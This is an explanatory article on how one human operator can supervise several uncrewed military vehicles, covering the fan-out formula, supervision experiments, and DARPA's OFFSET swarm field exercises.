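# Human supervision of several autonomous military vehicles at once

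## What it means for one person to supervise several vehicles

An uncrewed vehicle is a truck, boat, aircraft, submersible or ground robot with nobody aboard to drive it. People direct it remotely, and they have often outnumbered the vehicles. In 2007, the Predator and the Shadow, two American drones, each needed a crew of two (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, 2007). Armed forces have long wanted one operator (the person who directs or supervises a vehicle while it works) to be able to look after several vehicles. The number of vehicles that one operator supervises at the same time is called the span of control.

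Draper and van Breda, introducing the work of a NATO research group on the subject, described a future in which a single supervisor controls several autonomous vehicles. Their group agreed on 15 technology demonstrations in eight countries. *HRI Literature Review* (Morton, 2012), a survey for the Canadian defence department, concluded that nobody had yet achieved this kind of control in military use. Draper and van Breda also noted that NATO countries were already using uncrewed vehicles for "dull, dirty, or dangerous" tasks. Clearing mines and moving supplies fit that description especially well.

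### From remote driving to independent action

Two examples of vehicles a person might supervise are an army truck that carries fuel along a road and a boat that tows a sonar through water that may contain mines. The truck is generic, but the boat is real. The U.S. Navy's *Mine Countermeasures Unmanned Surface Vehicle (MCM USV)* (2025) describes a "semi-autonomous", diesel-powered aluminium craft that can tow either a minehunting sonar or minesweeping gear.

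The simplest way to run the truck or the boat without a crew is teleoperation, in which a person drives it continuously from a distance. The truck's operator watches a camera picture and works the steering and brakes over a radio link, and the boat's operator holds the course by hand. This takes nearly all of one person's attention, so one operator drives one vehicle. Murphy (2019), in *Introduction to AI Robotics*, called teleoperation the state of the practice for most mobile robots in the US defence department. She treated it as a respectable method in its own right and as a stage towards machines that accept a task and carry it out. She also warned that it is unlikely to work as the fail-safe mode for most robots. This is a serious problem for one person supervising several vehicles, because an operator who suddenly has to drive one of four trucks must first work out where it is and what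 surrounds it, while nobody watches the other three.

Under supervisory control the operator sets goals, watches, and steps in when needed, while a computer does the steering. Cummings and colleagues break the work into three nested loops:

- The motion loop keeps the vehicle stable and moving as it should. For the truck this means steering, throttle and brakes; for the boat, rudder and engine.
- The navigation loop gets the vehicle from place to place, past obstacles and away from forbidden areas.
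- The mission loop covers the purpose of the trip: what the sonar has found, or whether the fuel should go to a different unit.

A fourth activity, checking that the engine, sensors and radio are healthy, runs alongside and tends to be what a busy operator drops first.

The order of the loops matters because a failure in an inner loop disrupts the loops outside it. A boat that can't hold a course can't follow a search track, and a boat off its track produces a useless sonar record. An operator who has to steer by hand has little attention left for navigation and less for the mission. Every experiment on multiple aircraft that Cummings and colleagues compared had automated the motion loop, mostly without discussion of the choice. Span of control starts to grow once software takes over that loop, and grows further as software takes over navigation.

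At the far end of the range, the vehicle acts independently. The truck receives a destination and finds its own route, even if a bridge is blocked. The boat receives an area of sea, searches it, re-examines anything suspicious and reports when it has finished. A real vehicle can be at different points on this range for different functions, so Cummings and colleagues gave each experiment a separate automation score for each loop. The word "autonomous" alone describes a vehicle poorly, because a boat that steers itself without help may still need a person to look at every sonar image.

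### In the loop and on the loop

When a human is in the loop for a particular action, the action doesn't happen until a person approves or performs it. *Trusted Autonomy* describes a machine that works for a while, then stops and waits for a command. When a human is on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. *Principles into Practice* adds a looser arrangement, over the loop, in which a person has strategic oversight but no detailed control.

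Researchers on aircraft control have their own names for nearly the same pair. Under management by consent, the computer proposes one course of action and carries it out if the operator agrees. Under management by exception, the computer announces what it is about to do and gives the operator a limited time to veto it. The difference matters when the operator is busy, confused or asleep, because the action then goes ahead under management by exception but not under management by consent.

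During the war in Iraq, US Army crews ran the Patriot air-defence missile system under management by exception, meaning it would fire unless they vetoed the engagement within about 15 seconds. The system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Cummings and colleagues point to confusing and often incorrect displays, crews who admitted they lacked training, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it.

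Consent also has a drawback, because every approval adds to the operator's work. An operator supervising one boat may have minutes between requests, but with eight boats the requests queue. The experiments in the review gave conflicting results on whether consent or exception works better. In one set, with up to four aircraft, consent produced the best performance and the best situation awareness, meaning the operator's knowledge of what each vehicle is doing, what surrounds it and what will happen next. In other work, exception improved performance on scheduling tasks for several aircraft. In a third experiment, with simulated combat drones, operators were formally in the loop but approved proposals by habit because the proposals were usually right, and so they attacked more things that were not targets. The value of requiring approval depends on how much time and information the operator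 has, and supervising more vehicles reduces both.

A human can be in the loop for some of a vehicle's actions and on the loop for others. The Navy plans a mine-destroying payload, Barracuda, for its boat. According to the U.S. Navy, the system finds a mine-like object again autonomously, and an operator then directs the object's destruction. The human is therefore in the loop for the explosion, but on the loop for steering, because someone on the host ship can watch the boat follow its course and intervene. The truck can work the same way. It may brake for an obstacle unprompted but need a soldier's permission before leaving the road to drive around it. Whether a human is in the loop therefore depends on which action is meant. The US directive on autonomous weapons, for instance, concerns human judgment over the use of force, not steering.

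### Why mines and convoys came early

Mines are cheap to lay and slow to clear. The US National Research Council's scientific review *Oceanography and Mine Warfare* (2000) found that the cost of countering mines is out of proportion to their price. At Wonsan, Korea, in 1950, about 3,000 mines kept a fleet of 250 ships waiting off the coast while ten American minesweepers tried to open a channel.

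Clearing mines also puts people in danger, whichever of the two basic methods a navy uses. Minesweeping means towing gear through an area to cut mines loose from their moorings or set them off, without locating each one first. Minehunting means searching for individual mines with sensors and dealing with them one by one. In their manual *Mine Warfare* (1996), the U.S. Navy and Marine Corps preferred hunting where conditions allowed, because a sweeping ship generally has to pass over or near a mine before the gear behind it takes effect. The American ships that did this work around 2000 carried 51 people in the smaller class and 84 in the larger. If an uncrewed boat goes in first, the ship and its crew can stay outside the danger area.

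The work also suits an autopilot because a search consists of parallel tracks at a set spacing, and satellite navigation lets a vessel reliably return to the same track. The 1996 manual lists a Swedish remote-control catamaran, the SAM, for sweeping shallow water, so navies were taking crews off minesweepers well before boats could navigate themselves. Interest extends beyond the United States. Naval Today's *NATO explains how naval mines are fought* mentions a Danish force that locates mines with drones.

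Convoy driving is similarly dangerous and tedious. Roadside bombs and ambushes threaten every truck in the column, yet most of the drivers spend hours just following the vehicle in front. That task is narrow enough to partly automate. In a leader-follower convoy, soldiers drive the lead truck and uncrewed trucks follow its path, so the software doesn't have to choose a route or judge whether a track will bear the weight. But roads have other people close by, which open water mostly doesn't, and a civilian car that pulls in between two trucks creates a problem within seconds.

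### The stages of the work, and where a person decides

The 1996 manual divides minehunting into detection, classification, localisation, identification and neutralisation. Localisation, the exact plotting of a position, fits naturally with classification, which leaves four stages:

1. **Search.** The sonar passes along the planned tracks and picks up echoes that could be mines. People choose the area, the number of tracks and the spacing.
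2. **Classify.** A closer look, usually with a sharper sonar, sorts mine-like objects from harmless ones. Under the manual's rule, an object stays on the mine-like list unless the operator can confidently rule it out. The crew plots its position to a thousandth of a minute of latitude, which is a little under two metres.
3. **Identify.** A diver or a remotely operated vehicle with a camera establishes whether the object really is a mine. The Navy's uncrewed boat tows a sonar that can also take optical images of mines on the seabed, and people use these images after the mission.
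4. **Neutralise.** A person decides to destroy the mine, disable it or remove it. Someone then has to check the result, because an explosion doesn't prove that the mine is dead.

Software can take over much of the search for mines, but people still have to judge whether the objects it finds are mines. American planners put a seabed in the worst clutter class if it has more than 40 harmless mine-like objects per square nautical mile. At that density, the manual's example of a shipping channel, half a mile wide and ten miles long, would contain more than 200 of them. Adding search boats produces more sonar images for somebody to examine.

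One unit can carry out every stage, or two units can split them. In the procedure American crews call "blow as you go", the unit that finds a mine destroys it before continuing the search. In "bumper pool", one unit searches and classifies, and another comes later to identify and neutralise. An operator with three boats on steady search tracks has a much lighter job than one with three boats each approaching a live mine, though both have a span of control of three.

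In minesweeping, the gear acts on every mine it can reach in its path, so nobody approves each explosion individually. Instead, a person chooses the area, the type of sweep and the start time beforehand.

Before a convoy run, officers choose the route, timing, load and escort. Soldiers then load and check the trucks and connect the followers to the leader. On the road, the lead driver sets the path and speed, and the followers' software keeps the distance. If all goes well, nobody has to make decisions about individual followers for long stretches. But if a follower can't detect the truck ahead, or stops because its sensors misidentify a bush as a wall, a person has to decide whether to wait, override the stop, send a driver back or abandon the truck. Under fire, the commander must decide whether to drive through, halt or shoot back, with fewer soldiers in the column than if every truck had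 a crew. At the destination, people usually take over to park and unload.

### Three ways of counting people per vehicle

A navy can learn very little about how many people it needs from a claim that "one person controls four boats", even if the claim is true. Reising and Taylor wrote in an earlier NATO study that no system is truly uninhabited, since operators always remain involved somehow. *The US Navy Breaks New Ground with USV Autonomy*, an Ocean News trade article generally favorable to drone boats, points out that every operator and technician has to come aboard ship, where each needs a bunk and meals and creates work for others.

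The number of people per vehicle depends on which jobs are counted. In an invented example, a ship sends out four boats, and one operator watches all of them. Two analysts examine the sonar images, six sailors launch, recover and refuel the boats, two technicians repair them, and one safety officer keeps other traffic away. Including the operator, that makes twelve people. A commander ashore must also approve every explosion, both for this ship and for a second one just like it.

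| Count | In the example |
|---|---|
| Vehicles per operator | 4 boats to 1 person |
| Vehicles per whole crew | 4 boats to 12 people, or 1 to 3 |
| Vehicles per person authorised to use force | 8 boats to 1 person |

These counts can change by different amounts. Suppose the same ship had earlier needed one operator for each boat, for a crew of fifteen. Quadrupling the number of boats per operator has then cut the crew by only a fifth, to twelve. This saving is useful, but a planner who had heard only "four times as many boats per operator" would expect a much larger one. The difference grows if the ship works around the clock in three shifts, because it then needs three operators, even though each still supervises four boats at a time.

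Researchers have studied vehicles per operator the most, and fan-out, a formula for the largest number of vehicles one operator can keep working acceptably, applies only to this count. Vehicles per whole crew determines how many people a force saves and how many it still has to put near the danger. Vehicles per authorised person depends less on the machines than on how often a decision about force comes up and how long it takes to make properly. This count hardly matters for a column of unarmed supply trucks until somebody attacks. All three counts apply to every case that follows, from experiments with robot swarms to mine clearance in the Strait of Hormuz, and a figure published for one can't be used for the other two.

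## How many vehicles one operator can handle: the fan-out formula and its laboratory tests

The fan-out formula began as a way to judge robot controls. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003) proposed several measures of how much of a user's attention a robot takes up. If a robot needs little attention, its user has free time to operate others, and fan-out converts that time into a number of robots.

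### The basic formula

The calculation needs two measurements. Neglect time (NT) is how long the operator can leave a vehicle alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to attend to one vehicle before leaving it alone again. Crandall and Cummings (2007) explain in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* that IT includes working out the vehicle's situation, deciding what to tell it and entering the instruction.

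Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, show with a timeline how the formula follows from these two times. For a group of search boats, it works like this:

1. The operator attends to the first boat for a time IT and then leaves it alone for a time NT. The cycle lasts NT + IT and then starts again.
2. During NT the operator is free. Every other boat needs IT, so NT/IT more boats fit into the gap.
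3. Adding the first boat gives the total:

FO = NT/IT + 1 = (NT + IT)/IT

Suppose a boat can run alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention. The operator has nine free minutes in each ten-minute cycle, enough for nine more boats, so the fan-out is 9/1 + 1 = 10.

That leaves no time to take a break or answer the radio. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the operator in the example should have seven boats, even if nothing goes wrong.

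Neglect time also depends on what performance someone decides is acceptable. A navy that lets a boat stray 50 metres from its track can leave it alone for longer than a navy that allows five. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, avoided this choice by basing their equation on a robot's activity time instead. But Crandall and Cummings point out that a robot counts as active whenever it is doing something, whether or not it is useful.

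The answer of ten boats holds only if the boats are identical, since one pair of times stands for all of them, and their tasks are independent. Tasks aren't independent in a leader-follower convoy, where one stalled truck can hold up every truck behind it, or in a swarm whose members divide one task among themselves. Nehme and Cummings add three conditions about the operator's attention. Requests for help must come one at a time and get an instant answer, the operator must never sit idle while a boat needs help, and the operator must always turn to the right boat. Real operators and boats don't meet these conditions. Even if the averages are nine minutes and one minute, two boats will sometimes need help in the same minute.

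### Adding the time vehicles spend waiting

People can switch quickly between complex problems, but they solve them one at a time. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added wait time (WT), the time a vehicle spends needing attention and not getting it. They distinguish three ways in which a vehicle loses time:

- **During the interaction.** The operator has turned to the boat but still has to reorient, which means recalling what this boat was doing and why. Then the operator has to find a solution, and the boat waits for that too.
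- **In the queue.** The operator knows that the boat needs help but is busy with another one.
- **Unnoticed.** The operator has lost situation awareness and doesn't realise that the boat needs anything. This can last from seconds to minutes.

Cummings and Mitchell count reorientation and problem-solving as part of interaction time. They had no way to measure reorientation separately, because mouse clicks showed which drone a person had selected but not when that person had understood its situation. The other two kinds of waiting add up to WT, and the formula becomes:

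FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

In the example, NT is still nine minutes and IT one minute. If each interaction also involves two minutes of waiting, the full cycle takes twelve minutes and the estimate falls from ten boats to 9/(1 + 2) + 1 = 4.

This version counts waiting as time the operator has used, which is only partly true. While one boat waits in the queue, the operator is working on another, so the formula counts the same minute twice. Waiting also depends on the number of boats, so a WT measured with four boats won't hold for eight. Cummings and Mitchell describe their result as a cautious upper limit and don't claim it predicts the exact number a person could control.

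To see how much waiting matters, they built a simulation in which one person supervised four drones on a mission against enemy air defences. The drones flew planned routes by themselves. The person rerouted them when threats or targets changed, decided when to arm and fire, and answered occasional questions from a simulated superior. Twelve people took part, nine of them serving officers or members of an officer training corps, though none had operated a drone in service. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each completed two half-hour sessions. One session had seven events that required new plans, and the other had 13.

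Each participant used one of four scheduling displays, with three people per display. The first was a table of times and targets. The second showed the same information as coloured timelines. The third also highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and recommended changes to the schedule. The fourth used management by exception, meaning that the system armed and fired automatically unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

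On average, a drone waited 82 seconds while the operator dealt with it, 35 seconds in the queue, and 264 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed the problem. A problem counted as unnoticed only if it existed while the operator was doing nothing else. Typically, the operator forgot to fire and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a threatened area. Unnoticed problems caused 63% of all waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one.

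Cummings and Mitchell then calculated fan-out for the busier session, with and without the waits. Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by between 36% and 67%, depending on the display. The drop was 36% under management by exception, which had relieved people of arming and firing but hadn't stopped them from missing problems. Each percentage rests on the performance of three people, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying the results widely, so the exact sizes of the drops are weak evidence. There is better support for the finding that unnoticed problems wasted far more time than queues, since it held in both the quiet and the busy sessions.

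### Comparing the prediction with what people managed

Checking a calculated capacity requires giving people more and more vehicles until adding another no longer helps. Crandall and Cummings did this with simulated ground robots. Twelve people each worked with teams of two, four, six and eight robots. They had eight minutes to get objects out of a maze before it "blew up" with any robots still inside. The robots chose their own paths to a destination. To pick up an object, the person had to find a particular city on a map of the United States, which stood in for identifying something in a camera picture.

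The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off. Teams of six and eight collected only about three more objects than teams of two, although they brought some from deeper in the maze. People with six or eight robots also lost more robots when time ran out than people with two or four. Crandall and Cummings put the real capacity at four to six robots, and add that the best number depends on how much a robot is worth compared with an object.

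They then tried to predict that capacity from each team size separately, as an engineer would who had data from only one test. The basic formula's prediction rose almost in step with the number of robots in the test. It was in the right range when the data came from teams of six or eight, but too low when they came from small teams.

The cause was neglect time, which depended on the number of robots in the team as well as on the robot itself. People with two robots had time to correct routes that looked odd, which cut neglect time short, while people with eight let each robot run to its destination. People with larger teams also sent robots further into the maze, which lengthened the runs. Interaction time differed by only slightly more than two seconds between the smallest and largest teams. A navy that measured neglect time with one boat per operator would probably underestimate how many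 boats an operator could handle.

The version with wait times gave more consistent estimates across team sizes, but all were below four. People therefore exceeded the intended upper limit, perhaps partly because queue time was counted twice. Crandall and Cummings tested four methods, and none reliably predicted what people achieved. They also note that their robots always had exact position data, which real robots usually lack, so the range of four to six applies to this maze and not to robots in general.

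### What was behind "four to five" and "up to twelve"

Two figures recur in discussions of operator capacity, four to five vehicles per person and up to 12. Both appear in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, which compares earlier experiments where software always ran the motion loop. The vehicles were all simulated and quite different from each other.

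| What one person controlled | Largest number | What else the computer did |
|---|---|---|
| Small drones such as the Shadow | 1 | Nothing |
| The same drones | 2 | Helped with either navigation or the mission |
| Drones looking for targets | 4 | Proposed routes and mission actions |
| Combat drones | 4 | Proposed routes and targets for approval |
| Combat drones attacking air defences | 5 | Proposed routes, and offered or proposed mission actions |
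| Munitions that search an area for targets | 8 | Navigated alone and proposed mission actions |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight | 12 | Navigated alone and proposed mission actions for approval |

The figure of 12 missiles comes from an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in which operators intervened only at the mission level. A missile in flight needs unusually little supervision because it travels fast and in one direction, has little fuel for changes of plan, and never has to return, refuel or deal with civilian traffic. The eight search munitions needed little supervision for the same reasons, and they also relied on abilities that no real system had at the time, such as choosing among themselves which one should attack. It is not reasonable to expect one operator to handle either number of trucks or mine-clearing boats.

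The figure of five is an estimate based at least partly on the air-defence simulation that Cummings and Mitchell used, in which nobody had more than four drones. Most of the experiments in the comparison also lacked a measured standard of success. Experts watched and judged whether the operator was coping, which is a legitimate method but makes results from different laboratories hard to compare.

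A later series of tests shows how much the number of vehicles one operator can handle depends on the task. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) reports tests with experienced military operators in a simulated control room. In the first study, five operators only monitored the health of drones, such as their engines and communications. With a paper checklist and one drone on the screen at a time, they found monitoring five drones exhausting within an hour. After several improvements to the display, one person could monitor about 15.

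In the second study, ten operators controlled drones and their cameras. They followed a vehicle through a city better with two linked drones than with one, keeping it locked on camera 42% of the time instead of 31%. Then they had to guard a building, track a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline with three drones. Seven of the ten gave up before the end. After further tests with better tools, Porat and colleagues concluded that one person could control at most three drones. The span of control for similar operators could thus be 15 or three, depending on whether they were checking engines or watching the ground.

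Ground vehicles were harder still. Porat and colleagues had operators patrol a fence with a remote-controlled vehicle that moved at 7 kilometres per hour. When one person drove and another watched the fence, the watcher took an average of three seconds to spot a hazard and missed 2% of them. One person doing both jobs took nine seconds and missed 5%. Yet a person who only watched handled the cameras of five vehicles almost as well as the two-person crew had handled one. Only three people took part in the single-operator tests, but the difference is large and easy to explain, because driving interrupts watching. Satellite navigation helps the driver less than it helps a drone pilot, because an error of a metre or two hardly matters in the air but can put a truck in a ditch.

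### Vehicles that can wait and vehicles that cannot

A boat at the end of its search track can usually hold its position until the operator gets to it, and a truck can stop at the side of a quiet road. These vehicles lose time when they wait, so a sensible model puts them in a queue and calculates how long the queue becomes and how much work is lost to waiting.

Other vehicles can't wait, or can't wait safely. A drone about to enter the range of an air-defence missile needs a new route immediately, and so does a truck in an ambush. Cummings and Mitchell mention underwater vehicles that have to surface to communicate, for which delay can be extremely hazardous. A model for such vehicles has to include operator time reserved in advance, so that somebody is free whenever a vehicle needs attention.

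The two assumptions lead to different numbers even when the vehicles need the same amount of help. Suppose again that each vehicle needs the operator for one minute in ten, and that the calls come at random. With four vehicles, two or more will need help at the same moment about 5% of the time. With ten, this rises to about 26%. An overlap would leave a search boat idle for a minute, but it may mean losing a drone that is under fire, so even four drones could be too many.

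Designers can make some vehicles safer to leave waiting by giving them a default action, such as circling or returning to base, for when the operator doesn't respond. Cummings and Mitchell accept that most vehicles can follow a contingency plan like this, but expect the mission to suffer if waits grow unexpectedly. A truck that stops automatically, for example, avoids a collision but becomes an easy target.

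For vehicles that can wait, the order of service also matters. If one boat needs five minutes of attention and another needs thirty seconds, serving the second boat first means that the boat left waiting is idle for thirty seconds rather than five minutes. *Scheduling for Humans in Multirobot Supervisory Control* tested a similar method, which prioritizes tasks so that robots return to independent work sooner. In simulations of an area survey, robots covered ground much faster with this method than when the operator served them in order of arrival. The choice of schedule also changed the largest number of robots one person could manage, even though the abilities of the robots and the operator stayed the same.

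### What more automation costs

More automation should raise fan-out, because a vehicle that handles more by itself has a longer neglect time. But people pay less attention to a machine that rarely needs them. An operator who stops checking a system because it has worked well so far has become complacent. This differs slightly from automation bias, the Patriot crews' problem, which concerns a particular recommendation. Operators can also lose skill, since someone who takes over a vehicle twice a year gets little practice, and the problems left for them tend to be the unusual ones.

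An invented case shows how these effects can cancel the gain. The four-boat operator from the earlier example gets better software, which doubles neglect time from nine minutes to 18. But the operator now looks at the screen less, so the average wait rises from two minutes to five. Fan-out is 18/(1 + 5) + 1, which is still 4.

Operators can lose situation awareness under heavy load, when vehicles compete for their attention, and under light load, when they get bored. Cummings and Mitchell had expected their third display, which recommended schedule changes, to help maintain awareness because it kept people involved with the drones. But in the busier session, people using it missed more problems than people under management by exception. They became absorbed in following the computer's suggestions for a better schedule, where solving one predicted conflict sometimes created another, and they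 lost track of the drones. By the calculation that includes waiting, this group couldn't effectively control even the four drones it had.

Making the automation reliable helps only up to a point. People stop trusting a system that is often wrong, and in one of the experiments in *Automation Architecture* this problem grew worse with the number of vehicles. But in work on small drones included in the same comparison, Dixon and colleagues found that performance fell as workload rose even when the automation was perfectly reliable.

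### Adding a second operator

If one person can't handle all the vehicles, a commander can add another person. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo tested this in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* with 48 people, 16 working alone and 32 in pairs, nine of which were married couples. The task was simulated bomb disposal. In the simpler form, participants had six robots that searched buildings for bombs and needed close guidance. In the harder form, they also had eight robots that swept the ground outside for mines and mostly worked by themselves once somebody had drawn a search area.

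After 20 minutes of the simpler task, people working alone found five bombs on average, and pairs found about seven. In the harder task, single operators found 28 mines and pairs found 30.5, or about 9% more.

Whetten and colleagues blame the task more than the participants. There were only five buildings to search, so adding robots soon stopped helping, an effect they call task saturation. Most of the mines lay around the entrances, and participants cleared these early. The rest were scattered and took longer to find, which the researchers call task diffusion. In real minefields, too, the last few mines can take a disproportionate share of the time.

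But the pairs had an easier time. Each member actively controlled at least 35% fewer robots than a person working alone. In the harder task, members of pairs answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander and reported 27% less time pressure. Three-quarters of the single operators thought they had been at least somewhat unsuccessful, while nearly 69% of the people in pairs considered their results satisfactory or better. A second operator would have little value for a navy that counts only mines, but might have more for one worried about unexpected events.

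Pairs in which one person ran most of the mine-sweeping robots found more mines (a strong correlation, 0.89). There was no such correlation for bombs. Nobody had assigned these roles, so the more capable pairs may have chosen to divide the work this way.

Whetten and colleagues then used a computer model to estimate the benefit of spare capacity. An operator working at full fan-out returns to each robot only when its performance falls to the minimum, while an operator with fewer robots can return earlier and keep them working well. In the model, a team did best when its operator used only half of the available capacity. Two operators with five robots each outperformed one operator with ten, even after 20% was deducted for the effort of coordinating. The one-half figure depends on the model's simple assumptions, such as performance that rises and falls linearly, but the reasoning applies more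 generally. Fan-out gives the largest number of vehicles that stay above the acceptable minimum, and a force may get more work from fewer vehicles that stay well above it.

Porat and colleagues found that operators who share drones duplicate each other's reports, a problem the bomb-disposal test didn't measure. Two operators sharing two drones to watch a building did about as well as one operator with the same two drones and some extra software tools, and described the job as almost boring. But they reported the same vehicle twice in 15% of cases, compared with 5% for the single operator, and took ten minutes to settle into the task instead of two. With three drones, a team of three missed 1% of vehicles entering or leaving and a single operator with the tools missed 3%, but a quarter of the team's reports were duplicates. With four drones, the single operators felt lost and some ignored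 the fourth picture, while the teams of four talked constantly and still duplicated each other's reports. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the teams, because they had no software tools. Porat and colleagues concluded that one operator does better when the cameras cover overlapping areas, and a team does better when the areas are unconnected.

### Is fan-out a human limit?

In the experiments, an operator's capacity changed with the display, the pace of events, the division of labour and even the number of vehicles in the test. These results don't support treating fan-out as a fixed human limit, like the number of digits a person can remember. Fan-out also depends on how much error a commander will tolerate, because a lower standard lengthens neglect time and so raises the estimate without any improvement in the system.

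Nehme and Cummings also object that the formula guarantees a minimum performance from each vehicle but doesn't measure whether the mission goes well. Their alternative adds up the cost of a mission, including targets missed and the expense of operating the vehicles. A force with too few vehicles misses targets, while one with too many pays for vehicles that the operator can't use properly. *Automation Architecture* reports one such calculation for combat drones, in which costs were lowest with between two and four drones per operator and performance fell markedly beyond about five. A force that aimed for the maximum fan-out would have bought more drones than it could use well.

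Some researchers doubt that the ratio of vehicles to operators deserves so much attention. According to Porat and colleagues, Hancock and colleagues argued in 2007 that clever design might allow one person to control several drones, but that this wouldn't make it a good idea. Porat and colleagues reached a similar view after their own tests. They recommend that each operator normally control two drones, with a third when needed, and call for more work on helping several operators share a group of drones.

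Engineers can still use the formula for a more modest purpose, to find where an improvement would help. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, use neglect time this way to work out how a robot's autonomy and interface design affect the time its operator has for other robots. The two times don't have to be constant for this, as long as they can be measured before and after a change.

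The four-boat example shows the method. Neglect time is nine minutes, interaction time one minute and waiting two minutes. There are three possible projects:

- A faster control panel halves interaction time. Fan-out rises from 4 to 9/2.5 + 1, or 4.6, which isn't enough for a fifth boat.
- Better alarms halve the waiting. Fan-out rises to 9/2 + 1, or 5.5, enough for five boats.
- Better navigation software doubles neglect time and leaves the waiting unchanged. Fan-out rises to 18/3 + 1, or 7.

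If the formula left out waiting, the first and third projects would look equally good, because each would raise the original figure from ten to 19. An engineer using that formula could spend the budget on a control panel and gain nothing.

The most recent of these experiments dates from 2016, and navigation software has improved a great deal since. Neglect times would probably be longer today, so the old capacity figures shouldn't be treated as current limits. The problem of unnoticed failures is less likely to have gone away, because longer neglect times give operators more opportunity to stop watching. Fairly simple engineering can reduce this problem. When Porat and colleagues added an alert for drones that had left their planned route, the average time operators took to notice fell from three minutes to five seconds.

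## One commander and a hundred robots: DARPA's OFFSET field exercises

In most of those laboratory tests the operator controlled vehicles one at a time, which kept the numbers small. DARPA, the US defence department's advanced research agency, wanted one person to direct far more by giving orders to groups. Its programme, OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), began in 2017 and held its final field exercise in November 2021. The roboticist Julie Adams gives the goal as up to 250 ground and air robots working across ten city blocks for three hours or more, in an Oregon State University interview titled *How many robots can a single human supervise?* An earlier project under the same programme manager had reached 50 drones, controlled by two people.

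Two teams of contractors, led by Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman, built competing systems. Raytheon's team included Adams's group at Oregon State University. Both teams used small wheeled rovers and drones, and Raytheon's robots cost about $750 to $3,900 each. The teams tested their swarms in mock towns that the US military uses to train for urban combat, where the robots had to scout buildings and find and secure a "high-value target".

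### Giving orders to a group

The Northrop Grumman team's paper, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023), explains the advantage of group orders by how fast the operator's work grows as robots are added. If every robot needs its own instruction, doubling the number of robots doubles the work. If the robots have to coordinate closely, the work can grow faster still. For example, an operator who uses two robots to push a box by its corners has to keep switching between them to hold it straight. But if one instruction serves a whole group, adding a robot to the group adds almost no work for the operator.

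By the fan-out formula, if the operator with ten search boats in the earlier example spent each minute of attention on a group of 20 robots instead of one boat, they could supervise ten groups, or 200 robots.

The gain depends on the robots not needing individual help. If one robot in each group of 20 gets stuck every cycle and takes another minute to free, interaction time doubles to two minutes. With neglect time still at nine minutes, fan-out falls to 9/2 + 1, or 5.5, so the operator can handle five groups, half as many as before.

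Prabhakar, Abraham and colleagues (2020), in *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control*, tested a simple group order with four rovers at one of the OFFSET exercises. The user shades part of a map on a touchscreen, and each rover works out its own path. If a quarter of the shading lies over a courtyard, the rovers should together spend a quarter of their time there. Each rover steers so as to reduce this measure of error:

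E = q Σ Λₖ(cₖ − φₖ)²

The terms φₖ describe the shading pattern, and the terms cₖ describe where the rovers have spent their time. The weights Λₖ make broad patterns count for more than fine detail, and q scales the total. The rovers only have to share their cₖ values with each other, so no central computer has to plan the search. A rover that loses contact keeps covering the whole area by itself, which wastes some effort but requires nothing from the user.

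### One order, step by step

The Raytheon team called the person who directed its robots the swarm commander, although the job was an operator's. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, describe the system in enough detail for readers to follow how it handles an order to inspect the outside of a building.

1. **The commander chooses a tactic.** The commander wears a virtual-reality headset that displays the town as a model on a table, with icons for the robots. The real robots are out of sight. The commander points a hand controller at the building and selects "Surveil" from a menu.
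2. **Software chooses the robots.** A program called the dispatcher receives the order. The commander can name particular robots or a labelled group, but can also leave the choice open. The dispatcher then picks robots that are close by and have the right equipment, such as forward-facing cameras for the walls and a downward-facing camera for the roof.
3. **The dispatcher sends instructions.** It translates the tactic into commands that the robots can carry out and transmits them over a local mobile-phone network.
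4. **Each robot finds its own way.** It plans a route and revises it as it meets obstacles. A drone climbs above the roofs and trees, flies to the building and descends beside the walls.
5. **The robots report back.** Their cameras read printed codes that stand for civilians, enemies, bombs and intelligence. If a robot reads a code for an enemy, an icon appears in the commander's model with a ring showing how far the threat reaches.
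6. **Software handles routine trouble.** When a drone's battery runs low, a replacement flies out automatically. A blocked robot first tries to plan a way out. If it stays blocked, the commander can "nudge" it, which moves it a fixed distance before it plans again.

The team did much of the work of dividing up the town before an exercise, when it prepared a plan containing many tactics and tested it in simulation. During the exercise, the commander released the plan in phases, pressing a single button for each, and added more tactics as the robots found things.

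In Northrop Grumman's system, the operator draws a symbol on the map, such as a circle for an overhead scan, and the software splits the chosen area into smaller regions with one job for each. Every available robot sends a bid, a score based on its distance from the job, its battery and its condition. A central program compares the bids and assigns the jobs. Taranta and colleagues preferred this to having the robots divide the jobs among themselves, because it reduced radio traffic and made it clear which robots would respond.

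### How hard the commander worked

Adams and colleagues measured the workload of the Raytheon team's two commanders during the final exercise, at Fort Campbell. Both commanders had helped develop the system since 2017 and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. The measurements cover 12 shifts. Because of rain, the team held four of them in a hotel conference room with only simulated robots.

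The researchers divided workload into five parts: thinking, speaking, listening, seeing and physical effort. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, while a microphone and a noise meter recorded sound. Every five seconds, software combined these measurements into a workload estimate from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload. About every ten minutes, the commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue.

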